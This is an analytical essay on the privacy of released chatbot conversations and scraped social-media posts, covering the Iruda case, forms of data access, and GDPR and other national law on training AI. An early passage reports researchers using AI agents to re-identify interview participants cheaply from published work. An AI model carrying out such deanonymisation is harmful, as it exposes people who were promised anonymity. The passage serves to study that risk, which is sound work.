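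Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work and had an AI agent search the web for it. The agent found the publication behind six of them, and each attempt cost under 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the scientists with their own agent. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right after comparing the transcripts with the academic profiles. The estimate that at least nine of the 125 are identifiable comes from this test, though the team says it can't fully verify the matches. When Wen and Li extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews, they found 43 matches, or 3.4%, that survived several rounds of checking. The share is probably lower because most people don't describe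 a published project.

Identifying the scientists can harm them and their colleagues. Some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills, and some criticised how colleagues worked or used AI, though those colleagues had not consented to anything. The risk also grows with time. One project that the agent nearly identified seemed to be still under review, and it will be easier to find once it is published.

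Li wrote to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. The company answered that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing more.

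Anthropic's answer is better than most organisations releasing conversations could give, because it asked the participants and they agreed. Its answer is weaker on whether they understood what they were agreeing to. The interviewer told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which is hard to reconcile with calling the redaction a courtesy. A scientist could easily leave out a name and an employer without realising that describing a paper's method was just as revealing.

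Anthropic's privacy policy for Anthropic Interviewer allows it to publish de-identified responses from interviews completed after 23 March 2026, in line with choices participants make during the session. The policy also allows it to share responses with selected researchers or journalists. Letting participants choose during the interview is an improvement, provided they are also told how easily an AI agent can trace a transcript back to them.

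### Iruda and the KakaoTalk messages

The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Iruda on private messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The messages came from users of the company's relationship-advice apps, who submitted chats to find out, for instance, how the other person felt about them. The chats therefore also contained messages from people who had submitted nothing themselves. Scatter Lab also posted some of the messages on GitHub.

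In January 2021, four civic groups called for an investigation into the chatbot Iruda (Choi, *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*). That April, South Korea's data-protection regulator found eight violations and imposed a total penalty of 103.3 million won, the first of its kind against an AI company in the country (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*).

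Some of the affected people sued and won. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion lines of chat from around 600,000 users without clear, meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. (Jo's article gives 600,000 as the number of conversations.) The company argued that it had pseudonymised the messages well enough, and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary. The court rejected both arguments and awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 won (then about $73) and 400,000 won. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported a month later that the company had appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as in effect but under appeal.

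The regulator's penalty comes to 172 won, or about 13 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The smallest court award was nearly 600 times that amount. If every user received that award, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, so lawsuits may deter such projects far more than the fine.

The 9.4 billion lines amount to more than 15,000 per user. If users' chat partners wrote half of them, about 4.7 billion lines came from people who had never dealt with Scatter Lab. Even if every user of the apps had fully consented, that consent would not have covered their partners' lines. The company could switch off its chatbot, but it could not recall any data others had copied from GitHub.

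### For and against release

Companies that run chatbots know far more than anyone else about what people do with them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* argues that without public data such as WildChat, all of that knowledge would stay inside for-profit companies. Zheng and colleagues think the companies withhold their logs for competitive reasons. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' own questions instead of outsiders'.

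Open data also lets others check results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which can't be made public, and repeated its analyses on WildChat, where anyone can look for mistakes. Smaller developers benefit too. Zheng and colleagues used conversations they had collected to train a small model that classified harmful messages about as well as GPT-4 in a test of 110 messages. Few university groups could afford to run a chatbot service to collect such examples.

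How much outsiders learn depends on who is in the data. The people who tried LMSYS's website were mostly hobbyists and researchers, and many of WildChat's users probably worked in IT. A finding about these users may not hold for the hundreds of millions who use chatbots to write e-mails. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also excludes WildChat data from September 2024 onwards because it contains large bursts of traffic that don't look like conversation. These problems are a reason to want better data, not to keep all logs secret.

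The more serious objection is that the people who benefit from a release are seldom the ones who bear its risks. A researcher can publish a paper based on Discord messages, but a teenager who wrote some of them gets no benefit and risks having classmates find them. Chatbot users at least got free access in return for their logs, but the friends or clients they wrote about got nothing and don't know the logs exist.

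These objections don't defeat the case for scrutiny, because scrutiny requires only that someone independent can study the conversations, even if the public can't download them.

### Forms of access

| | Who can read the conversations | Can others check a finding? | If someone withdraws | Can outsiders train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Yes | Old copies remain | Yes |
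| Access on application | Approved applicants | Yes, if approved | The archive can tell recipients to delete | If the terms allow it |
| Analysis without download | Nobody outside; software does the reading | Only from published totals | The holder deletes the conversation, past totals stay | No |
| No release | Only the holder, if anyone | No | The holder deletes the conversation | No |

Requiring people to apply for access protects a dataset only as well as the applicants are vetted. The conditions for *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had shared by public link on nine chatbot platforms, are lighter than those of Indiana University's archive. Users log in, promise not to pass the data on, and promise to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed. The deletion rule is sensible, but the maintainers can't see whether anyone follows it, so it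 mostly restrains people who would have behaved well anyway.

Anthropic tried the third option in 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any. The researchers wrote questions, such as what task a person was working on. Claude answered them for every conversation and sorted the answers into groups, and software dropped any group with too few people. Staff checked what remained, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts. The Stanford team found, for example, that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that had real consequences for others or were hard to undo.

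The privacy protection seems to have worked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London, given two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, could not identify anyone from the results. The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source program, so Anthropic plans to require more people per group.

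The findings are harder to trust because nobody can read the conversations to check whether Claude judged them correctly. If a question is worded as if there is a problem, Claude will find one in every conversation. Anthropic discarded one of the Oxford group's questions because its bad phrasing had probably produced misleading descriptions. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text, but some questions that worked there worked poorly on Claude's users, who have different habits. Testing the closed method therefore required an open dataset, which is a good argument for keeping some conversations public with the full consent of everyone in them.

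The company also kept control by choosing partners it already knew, and it could object to a write-up on grounds of privacy, safety, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because it disliked a finding. The process was slow and took a lot of staff time. Counts can't teach a model to reply, so this approach is useless to chatbot developers, but it answers many of the questions researchers give as their reason for wanting the logs.

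Keeping the data completely closed protects people from strangers but not from the company that holds their conversations, and the public has to rely on what that company chooses to report. It is the right choice for messages like those in the Iruda case, which the company should not have had for this purpose.

### A friend's messages in a donated log

Suppose the baker writes privately to a friend that the night shifts are making them ill and that they have started drinking to get to sleep. The friend, who has agreed to publication as WildChat's users did, pastes the messages into a free chatbot and asks how to reply. The friend's consent covers their own question, but nobody has asked the baker whether the messages can be published.

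Such cases are probably common. Of the 300 ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues, 62 had discussed personal relationships with it, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found private messages and e-mails in WildChat that users had pasted in word for word. The friend shouldn't be blamed for asking. People have always sought advice about one another, and a rule against it would mostly hurt those who need help. Publishing the log is harder to justify because it contains the baker's own words, whereas a newspaper that prints a letter to its advice column can change the details.

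A full release should therefore leave out the baker's messages, but they are hard to detect. A program that removes names will miss them because they contain none. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label conversations that quoted e-mails or messages, but dropped the category because fewer than 70% of the labels they checked were right. Today's models would do better. Even if the messages are removed, the chatbot's answer probably opens with sympathy about the drinking, so the releaser has to drop the entire conversation. The baker can't be expected to ask for that without knowing that the log exists, and anyone who knows the baker's posts about bread and night shifts might recognise who wrote the messages.

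Requiring researchers to apply for access to a chatbot log about a friend's drinking reduces the number of strangers who read it. Such limited access could be acceptable for a study of how chatbots advise people whose friends are in trouble, if an ethics board agrees that the researchers need the text and they quote none of it. But the smaller number of readers would be a poor reason to give the log to every approved applicant.

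Analysis without download suits this case best. The conversation becomes one of several hundred under a heading such as "replying to a friend in distress", and no outsider reads the messages. The public can learn how often people ask for this kind of help, with almost no harm to the baker. Refusing all access would hardly protect the baker any better, because the chatbot's operator has had the messages since the friend sent them. A developer who wants to teach a chatbot tact can pay people to write invented conversations.

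The service could also have asked for consent after each conversation. WildChat's users agreed to publication before typing anything, so the friend agreed without knowing that the log would include the baker's messages. ShareGPT's users decided whether to share each conversation after it ended. If the service did the same and asked whether the conversation contained anyone else's messages, the friend could keep the baker's messages from being published.

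## What EU data-protection law requires

The GDPR requires anyone who uses personal data to have one of six legal grounds, which include consent, a legal duty and a task in the public interest. EU law therefore doesn't always require consent before someone uses people's posts to train AI, although some press reports say it does. Developers who train on public posts usually rely on another ground, legitimate interest, which lets them use personal data without consent if they need it for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim.

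### Why a public post is still personal data

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. The Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its definition applies regardless of how many people can see the information. The baker's remark about working nights is information about whoever runs that account, and anyone can find the account by searching for the words.

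Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data that organisations get from sources other than the people it describes, including public sources. Organisations must tell those people, among other things, whether the source was publicly accessible. In 2008, under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a Finnish company that had published people's incomes from public tax records and a related company that sent the figures by text message to anyone who asked. The court held that data-protection law applied even to information that the media had already published in the same form, although it left room for an exemption for journalism.

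The GDPR doesn't cover posts by people who have died, or an airline's announcement of a delay. But a passenger's reply to the airline is personal data, so the GDPR covers at least part of almost every dataset of conversations.

### Who has to comply

Organisations established in the EU must follow the GDPR wherever the posters live. The Pisa researchers therefore owe the same duties to someone posting from Brazil as to someone posting from Rome. Organisations outside the EU must follow it only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what people do there. A Californian company with European chatbot users is probably covered, though it might argue that it trained the model before it offered anyone a service.

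European regulators have interpreted "monitoring" broadly, though a student in Ohio who records Bluesky's firehose for three hours has a fair argument that this doesn't qualify. In 2022, France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million. The American company had scraped billions of photos to build a search engine for faces. A dataset that people can search by user ID resembles that search engine more than a shuffled file of replies does.

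The GDPR also exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes. A hobbyist who saves posts to experiment with at home may well qualify, but not one who publishes them. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish worker who had put details about her colleagues on a web page, because the exemption doesn't cover publication to an indefinite number of people.

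### The regulators' draft guidelines

In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI models, but regulators judge each case. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* go into much more detail. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, which closed on 30 October. In mid-November the consultation page still offered only version 1, so the final text may differ.

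The EDPB defines scraping as using automated tools to extract and store information from publicly available web services. This seems to include recording the firehose, though Yan objected to calling that scraping. The draft covers only private bodies that train generative AI on data from outside their own organisation, whether they scrape it themselves or reuse a dataset someone else scraped. It leaves out public bodies, companies that train on their own users' data, and anyone who scrapes data only to hold it for others.

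Because of these exclusions, the draft doesn't directly address any of the three cases here. Van Strien released posts but apparently trained no model, the Pisa dataset came from public research institutions, and X trained Grok on posts from its own platform. The GDPR still applies to such cases, and regulators would probably reason about them in much the same way, since most of the draft interprets general rules.

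### Why consent rarely works

Scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they take, and the EDPB thinks they usually can't identify everyone and ask for consent beforehand. It also says that neither posting on a public page nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping for a particular purpose.

A small project can still rely on consent. If the baker agreed to the researcher's request to publish one reply, the researcher would have a valid legal ground that is easier to defend than legitimate interest. But the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so the baker could withdraw it even after the researcher's deadline of 1 June. What the researcher did before the withdrawal would remain lawful. The researcher could therefore use the deadline to tell the baker when withdrawal stops having much practical effect, but not to end the right to withdraw.

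### The three-part test for legitimate interest

A developer who relies on legitimate interest has to show that the interest is legitimate, that the data is necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. This part is easy to satisfy. The EDPB accepts that building a chatbot to assist users or detecting fraud can qualify. Developers who don't yet know what a general-purpose model will be used for should at least say whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific. Alpin Dale's stated goal for a set of two million Bluesky posts, "for you to have fun", would probably be too vague.

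Necessity means that the data serves the interest and that no equally effective method intrudes less on people's privacy. The EDPB suggests narrower collection, pseudonymised data or synthetic data. A developer who wants a chatbot to learn how people joke can reasonably argue that synthetic threads would be less effective. That argument doesn't justify keeping user IDs, exact times or follower counts, because a model learns to reply just as well without them. Developers therefore need to justify each field they keep, not just the dataset as a whole.

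Most disputes are about the last part, the balancing test. On the posters' side, the EDPB lists their interest in controlling their own data and the risk that large-scale collection makes them censor themselves. It mentions that anonymous posters might fear that an AI model with web search could identify them, and Lermen and colleagues have shown that this fear is realistic. Sensitive or private information weighs more heavily, as does a large collection that spans many years. The EDPB also counts the difficulty of deleting personal data from a trained model against developers.

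Developers can improve the balance with safeguards, such as leaving out risky sources, removing duplicates so that the model memorises less, or keeping a list of people who object, including those who object before collection starts. In the EDPB's Example 6, a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and can't rely on legitimate interest because it does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse.

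Example 7 is much closer to a chatbot trained on microblog posts. In it, the developer of a text model uses only freely accessible material that people have "manifestly made public". The developer also respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful output, makes it easy for people to exercise their rights, and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB says the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" here. A typical reply thread doesn't quite fit the example, however, because people also write about friends and relatives who have made nothing public.

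The draft is less clear about which safeguards count in a developer's favour. It says that measures the GDPR already requires shouldn't be mistaken for additional ones that improve the balance. But it lists excluding certain sources and pseudonymising data both as ways to meet the duty to collect no more than necessary and as additional measures. A developer who removes user IDs can't easily tell whether this counts as an additional measure or only fulfils a duty.

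Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that scrapers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but complains more broadly that the requirements don't always take these limits into account. This is a fair criticism of some of the duties. For example, deleting sensitive data from a dataset as soon as someone identifies it does little about a model that has already learned from that data. But the difficulty of complying could also be a reason to scrape less, and the EDPB can't waive the law just because a practice is hard to carry out lawfully.

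### What posters can reasonably expect

The balancing test also includes what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. This is a legal standard, so a survey can inform the answer but doesn't decide it. The EDPB tells developers to consider the kind of website, how openly the person published the material, any restrictions the site imposes, the relationship between the person and the developer, and whether the person is, for example, a child or a public figure. People who make something visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to use it, but the EDPB adds that they can't always expect every use by everyone.

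Two contrasting examples show how the platform's conduct matters. The last column applies the same questions to Bluesky at the time of van Strien's release:

| | Example 4 | Example 5 | Bluesky, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to scraping | None | robots.txt and a test to keep out bots | None against AI crawlers, and an open firehose |
| What the platform tells users | Others may scrape their content | It doesn't allow AI development with their data | It won't train generative AI on their posts itself |
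| Can users expect outsiders to train on their content? | Yes | No | Unclear |

A developer could argue that Bluesky resembled Example 4, because the company gave the posts to anyone who connected. A poster could reply that Bluesky's promise about AI was reassuring. The poster has the better argument for late 2024, when many people had just joined. That argument has since weakened, because the dispute and Bluesky's statements about other companies' scraping have made the practice better known.

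For outside developers, X is closer to Example 5, since its terms forbid them from training large models on its content. Users have much more reason to expect X itself to train on their posts.

Example 4 comes close to the circularity problem, because a platform can help make scraping lawful by telling users that it might happen. The EDPB limits this by saying that information alone isn't enough to create a reasonable expectation, but it doesn't say how much else is needed. A platform that warned users in its terms but left its data open would satisfy most of Example 4.

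In the draft, the EDPB advises scrapers to consider leaving out data that is freely accessible but that people can't reasonably be aware of exposing. Its example is a social network that sends a scraper more data than an ordinary user sees, such as timestamps supplied through an API. Bluesky's post records fit this description well. The EDPB presents the exclusion as a possible safeguard, not a general ban, but a developer who keeps exact times would still have to explain why.

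### Sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits the use of some kinds of data, including data that reveals political opinions, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which probably includes a post about the writer's own depression on an open account. But if someone replies that they are sorry a friend's brother is back in hospital, the reply reveals the brother's health, and he did not make that information public himself.

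In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban on processing sensitive data. This applies when an organisation collects sensitive and other data together, can't separate them at the time, and no exception covers the sensitive item. Applied literally, this would rule out almost every large collection of microblog posts.

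The EDPB sees a possible way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. In that case the court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training if:

- the activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways
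- sensitive data gets in only incidentally, despite efforts to keep it out
- the developer can't reliably tell in advance whether the material contains any
- the developer takes measures to keep it from spreading

Under these measures, the developer first has to filter out sensitive data before collection and delete any that gets through. It then has to test whether people can extract such data from the model, and it has to filter the model's answers and keep monitoring them after launch.

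This may be of limited help with microblogs. Political opinions are among the protected kinds of data, and people post about politics so often that a developer who collects everything can hardly call them incidental. The comparison with search engines is also imperfect, because a search engine links to a page and can remove the link, while a model is trained on the text itself. Releasing a dataset is even harder to justify, because it distributes all the sensitive data in the file, whereas a developer can at least try to stop a model from revealing such data.

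### Public notice instead of individual notice

Organisations that get personal data from a source other than the person it's about normally have to tell that person within a month. They don't have to if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must then make the information public. The EDPB says organisations shouldn't rely on this exception routinely unless they work on research, archiving or statistics. They have to weigh the effort of telling people against the effect on people of not being told, considering how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place.

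In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects up to 20 years of social media and forum material about thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers. The developer can inform them through a public notice if it also adopts safeguards, such as excluding pages on which people are directly identifiable. In another example, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and e-mail addresses, and has to inform each of them.

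A large Bluesky dataset resembles the first example in size, but almost every Bluesky page shows the author's handle, so the suggested exclusion would remove nearly everything if developers took it literally. A dataset from a Mastodon server with 5,000 members is closer to the second example. The dataset has no e-mail addresses, but the collector could message the members' accounts or ask the server's administrator to post an announcement.

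The public notice has to say what data the developer collected, why, on which legal ground and from which sources, and how people can exercise their rights. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of scraped web addresses and the dates of collection. Developers who reuse someone else's dataset should say how to contact whoever made it. This information helps journalists, regulators and people who already suspect that their posts were used. Few other people will see a page on an unfamiliar developer's website, since many of Meta's German users didn't remember a notification sent to them directly.

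### A hobbyist, a university and a platform

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon records a million Bluesky posts and publishes them with user IDs for anyone to use. Publication rules out the household exemption. The hobbyist could name a legitimate interest, such as giving small developers the kind of data that large companies already have. The release would still fail the necessity condition because it includes user IDs. It would probably also fail the balancing test, since anyone could search the file for a particular person and nobody could take back the copies already downloaded.

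Using random codes, removing exact times and filtering out sensitive posts would make the hobbyist's case much stronger, and restricting access would help further. The hobbyist would still have to publish a notice and respond to objections. According to the EDPB, someone who scrapes data isn't in principle responsible for what others do with it, so a developer who downloads the file needs a separate legal ground for training. The hobbyist remains responsible for the collection and the release. People's rights under the GDPR apply to datasets too, so the reply that papposilenus got, that a dataset isn't a service, would be irrelevant.

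A public university often can't use legitimate interest for its official work and relies on its public task instead, which needs a basis in EU or national law. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, can excuse researchers from informing everyone individually, and lets them refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. In return, researchers need safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary and pseudonymising it where possible.

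These provisions would help a team like Pisa's study polarisation. But because political opinions are sensitive data, the researchers also need a suitable national research law or have to argue that the posters made their opinions manifestly public. The provisions justify research, but someone who downloads an open dataset may want to build a commercial chatbot. An archive that checks each applicant's purpose, as Indiana University's does, therefore fits the provisions better than a file anyone can download. Companies can carry out research too, but product development doesn't qualify just because a company calls it research.

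Unlike a scraper, a platform that trains on its own users' posts can notify every user, offer a form for objecting before training starts, and exclude children's accounts. It therefore can't claim that telling its users would take too much effort. It also has to explain why posts that people wrote to talk to each other may be used for another purpose, especially if they wrote them before anyone mentioned AI. An objection form for account holders doesn't help people without accounts who appear in other people's posts. A platform can build a stronger case than the other two, but only if the notice, objection form and exclusions are in place before it starts training.

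### X and the Irish regulator

X did not use them in time. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied urgently to the Irish High Court over the training of Grok. On 8 August, the DPC announced that X had agreed to suspend its use of personal data from the public posts of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 (*The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). In September, X undertook to keep to these terms permanently, and the court struck out the case, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024).

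The undertaking gave posters a quick and concrete but limited result. It covered only data that X had processed over a period of less than three months. Because the case ended by agreement, the court never ruled on whether training on public posts was lawful.

The DPC returned to that question in April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into whether X's Irish company had lawfully processed European users' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The inquiry also covers transparency and whether X kept to the purposes for which it had collected the posts. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had announced no decision by early December 2026. A separate inquiry opened in February 2026 concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not training on posts (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

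The DPC has acted faster on newer practices. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, reported in November 2026 that X had stopped training on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) said that several companies had planned to train on private messages reached through such agents. The companies have now promised not to. The DPC said that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know about the agent. It has taken no comparable position against training on public posts, and reminded people that they can opt out of training.

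### Meta and the Cologne ruling

In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram content at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). It announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. On 23 May 2025, four days before the training began, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request from a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia to stop it.

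The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not have pursued it as effectively by less intrusive means, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise. In the balancing test, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public content, which search engines could also find. Meta had also said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and e-mail addresses, and users could object or make their content private. The court acknowledged that the data would include sensitive information and material about other people, including children, but concluded that Meta's interest still prevailed.

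The ruling is the clearest judicial support so far for training on public posts without consent. But the court made it in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, and neither regulators nor courts elsewhere have to follow it. The court also relied on safeguards that a platform can offer. An outside scraper unknown to the posters can't give them a comparable chance to object, and someone who releases posts with user IDs leaves in the kind of identifier that Meta promised to remove. The DPC was still discussing the training with Meta in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

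### Enforcement by negotiation

The DPC handled LinkedIn's plans in much the same way. In March 2025 LinkedIn told the regulator that it intended to train its own models on members' data from that November. After the DPC raised concerns, the company reduced the amount of data and the period it covered, made its notices clearer, did more to exclude members under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC saw no need for further action at the time, but required a report from LinkedIn within five months of the start of training. It stresses that it has neither approved the training nor found it compliant.

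The DPC relies heavily on this kind of informal supervision. Arthur Cox counts 498 such engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, when the DPC concluded only four large-scale inquiries. Negotiation can change a product before launch, when people's posts aren't yet in the model, but it produces no ruling that posters or smaller developers can rely on. LinkedIn's members know that their data got better protection than the company first planned, but they still don't know whether the training is lawful.

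Fines can take years to collect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the DPC's total fines at about €4.5 billion, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it is due. On paper, regulators can act more directly under Opinion 28/2024 by ordering a developer to delete an unlawfully collected dataset or, if necessary, the model trained on it. A company that has spent billions on a model might fear such an order more than a fine it can contest for years.

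### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to show that the processing is necessary, pass the balancing test, and give people an unconditional right to object. A related change would let AI developers process residual sensitive data if they tried to avoid collecting it and removed what they found.

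Lawmakers had not adopted the proposal by mid-2026. Arthur Cox's summary of the DPC's annual report, which appeared in June, lists the Digital Omnibus among the files the regulator was still monitoring. The EDPB's July draft applies the existing law without mentioning Article 88c.

Article 88c would probably change little on legitimate interest, because the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept that developers can rely on this ground. The change to the right to object could matter more to posters. At present they have to give reasons specific to their situation, and a developer with compelling grounds can refuse. Under Article 88c the baker could object without giving a reason, though only to developers known to have the post. The change on sensitive data would help developers most, since they would no longer have to argue that training a chatbot resembles running a search engine.

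## Other laws, platform rules and research ethics review

Outside the EU, someone who collects public posts may not need a legal basis. American state privacy laws mostly don't treat public posts as personal data. Platforms' terms and the ethics rules of universities and academic conferences fill parts of that gap, but posters can enforce hardly any of them.

### Why US state privacy laws leave out public posts

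About 20 US states have general privacy laws. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), covers for-profit businesses that have high revenues or handle large amounts of data, for instance by buying or selling the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year. It therefore usually doesn't cover university teams or hobbyists.

Even for large companies, the Act doesn't count "publicly available" information as personal information. This includes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, which clearly covers the baker's reply about overproofing. It also includes information that the person shared with someone else who then made it public, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. A post that a follower copies from a locked account should therefore keep its protection. Virginia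 uses a similar definition.

With this exemption, legislators largely accepted the "already public" argument. A company's duties depend on who could see a post, regardless of how many posts the company compiles. Legislators had a constitutional reason for this, because US courts generally protect the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information as free speech.

The exemption doesn't cover everything a company does with public posts. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a business draws about a person to build a profile are personal information, even if they come from public sources. If a company's software reads the baker's posts and labels the account "depressed", the baker can ask to see the label, although the posts themselves are exempt.

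Since January 2026, California has also required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contains personal information. The requirement uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so a developer who trained only on public posts could probably report that its data contains none.

California's attorney general and its privacy agency enforce the CCPA. Individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches. In Virginia, only the attorney general can enforce the state's privacy law.

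### India, Brazil and South Korea

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act's example is a woman who publishes personal data on social media while blogging her views. A company in Bengaluru could therefore train a chatbot on the baker's reply without giving notice, offering an objection form or naming a legal ground.

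The exemption doesn't cover what people post about each other, such as the reply about a friend's brother in hospital. The Act has no general ground like the EU's legitimate interest, so a company would usually need the brother's consent. This makes India more permissive than the EU about people's own posts but stricter about reply threads that mention others. Research is exempt if it follows set standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties begin in May 2027, and a new Data Protection Board will enforce them.

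Brazil's General Data Protection Law waives the consent requirement for data that people have manifestly made public, but preserves their other rights. Anyone who uses publicly accessible data must also consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. This resembles contextual integrity, because the reason for sharing information still matters once the information is public.

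In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, used the law to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais a day. The waiver of consent did not exempt Meta from its other duties. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta had agreed to notify users, make objecting easier and leave out minors' data for the time being.

South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the company Lawnb could sell access to a law professor's details, some of which it had taken from a university website. The court reasoned that people who publish information about themselves accept its collection and use to the extent that an outsider could infer from the publication. It considered what the information was, why the professor had published it and whether the company's use was related to that purpose.

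That reasoning works well for professional details but much less well for a microblog. An outsider could infer that the baker welcomes other bakers, but hardly that the baker agrees to have the posts used to train a chatbot. South Korea's privacy regulator, in its 2024 guidance on public data and AI, instead lets developers rely on legitimate interest, though Korean law requires that interest to *clearly* outweigh the person's rights. The Iruda ruling doesn't settle how courts will apply this test to public posts, because it concerned private messages.

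### The regulators' joint statements

In August 2023, 12 privacy regulators, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, jointly declared that public personal data remains subject to privacy law in most countries. They told social-media companies to protect users from unlawful scraping, for example by limiting how many profiles an account can visit in a day, and warned that a mass scrape could count as a data breach.

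Sixteen authorities signed a concluding statement in October 2024, after talks with several large platforms. They said that a platform that permits scraping needs a lawful basis, and must be open about what it allows and obtain consent where the law requires it. They also said that a contract with a scraper can't make unlawful scraping lawful.

Neither statement is law, and each authority can enforce only its own country's rules. The US Federal Trade Commission signed neither. The second statement still raises a difficult question for Bluesky, which has a good reason to give its feed to search engines and moderation tools but a weaker one to offer bulk downloads to people who provide no service on the network.

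### What platforms allow collectors to do

Platforms can impose stricter conditions than the law. X's *Developer Policy* lets developers share only the IDs of posts, users and direct messages, plus small amounts of full content. Without written permission, they may give any one recipient at most 1.5 million post IDs in 30 days. At that rate, sharing IDs for all 551 million rows of the X dataset mentioned earlier would take about 30 years. Academics may share IDs for non-commercial research, but only as many as the research needs and X has approved in writing. Researchers with access under the EU's Digital Services Act follow separate rules.

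| | AI training by outsiders | Passing posts on | Deleted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Forbidden | Mostly IDs, with a cap | The developer must delete them too |
| Reddit | Only with permission | Only with permission | The developer must delete them too |
| Bluesky | No ban in its developer guidelines | No general cap | Services need a way to delete content on request |
| Mastodon | Each server decides | Each server decides | Servers notify each other, but a collector may not hear |

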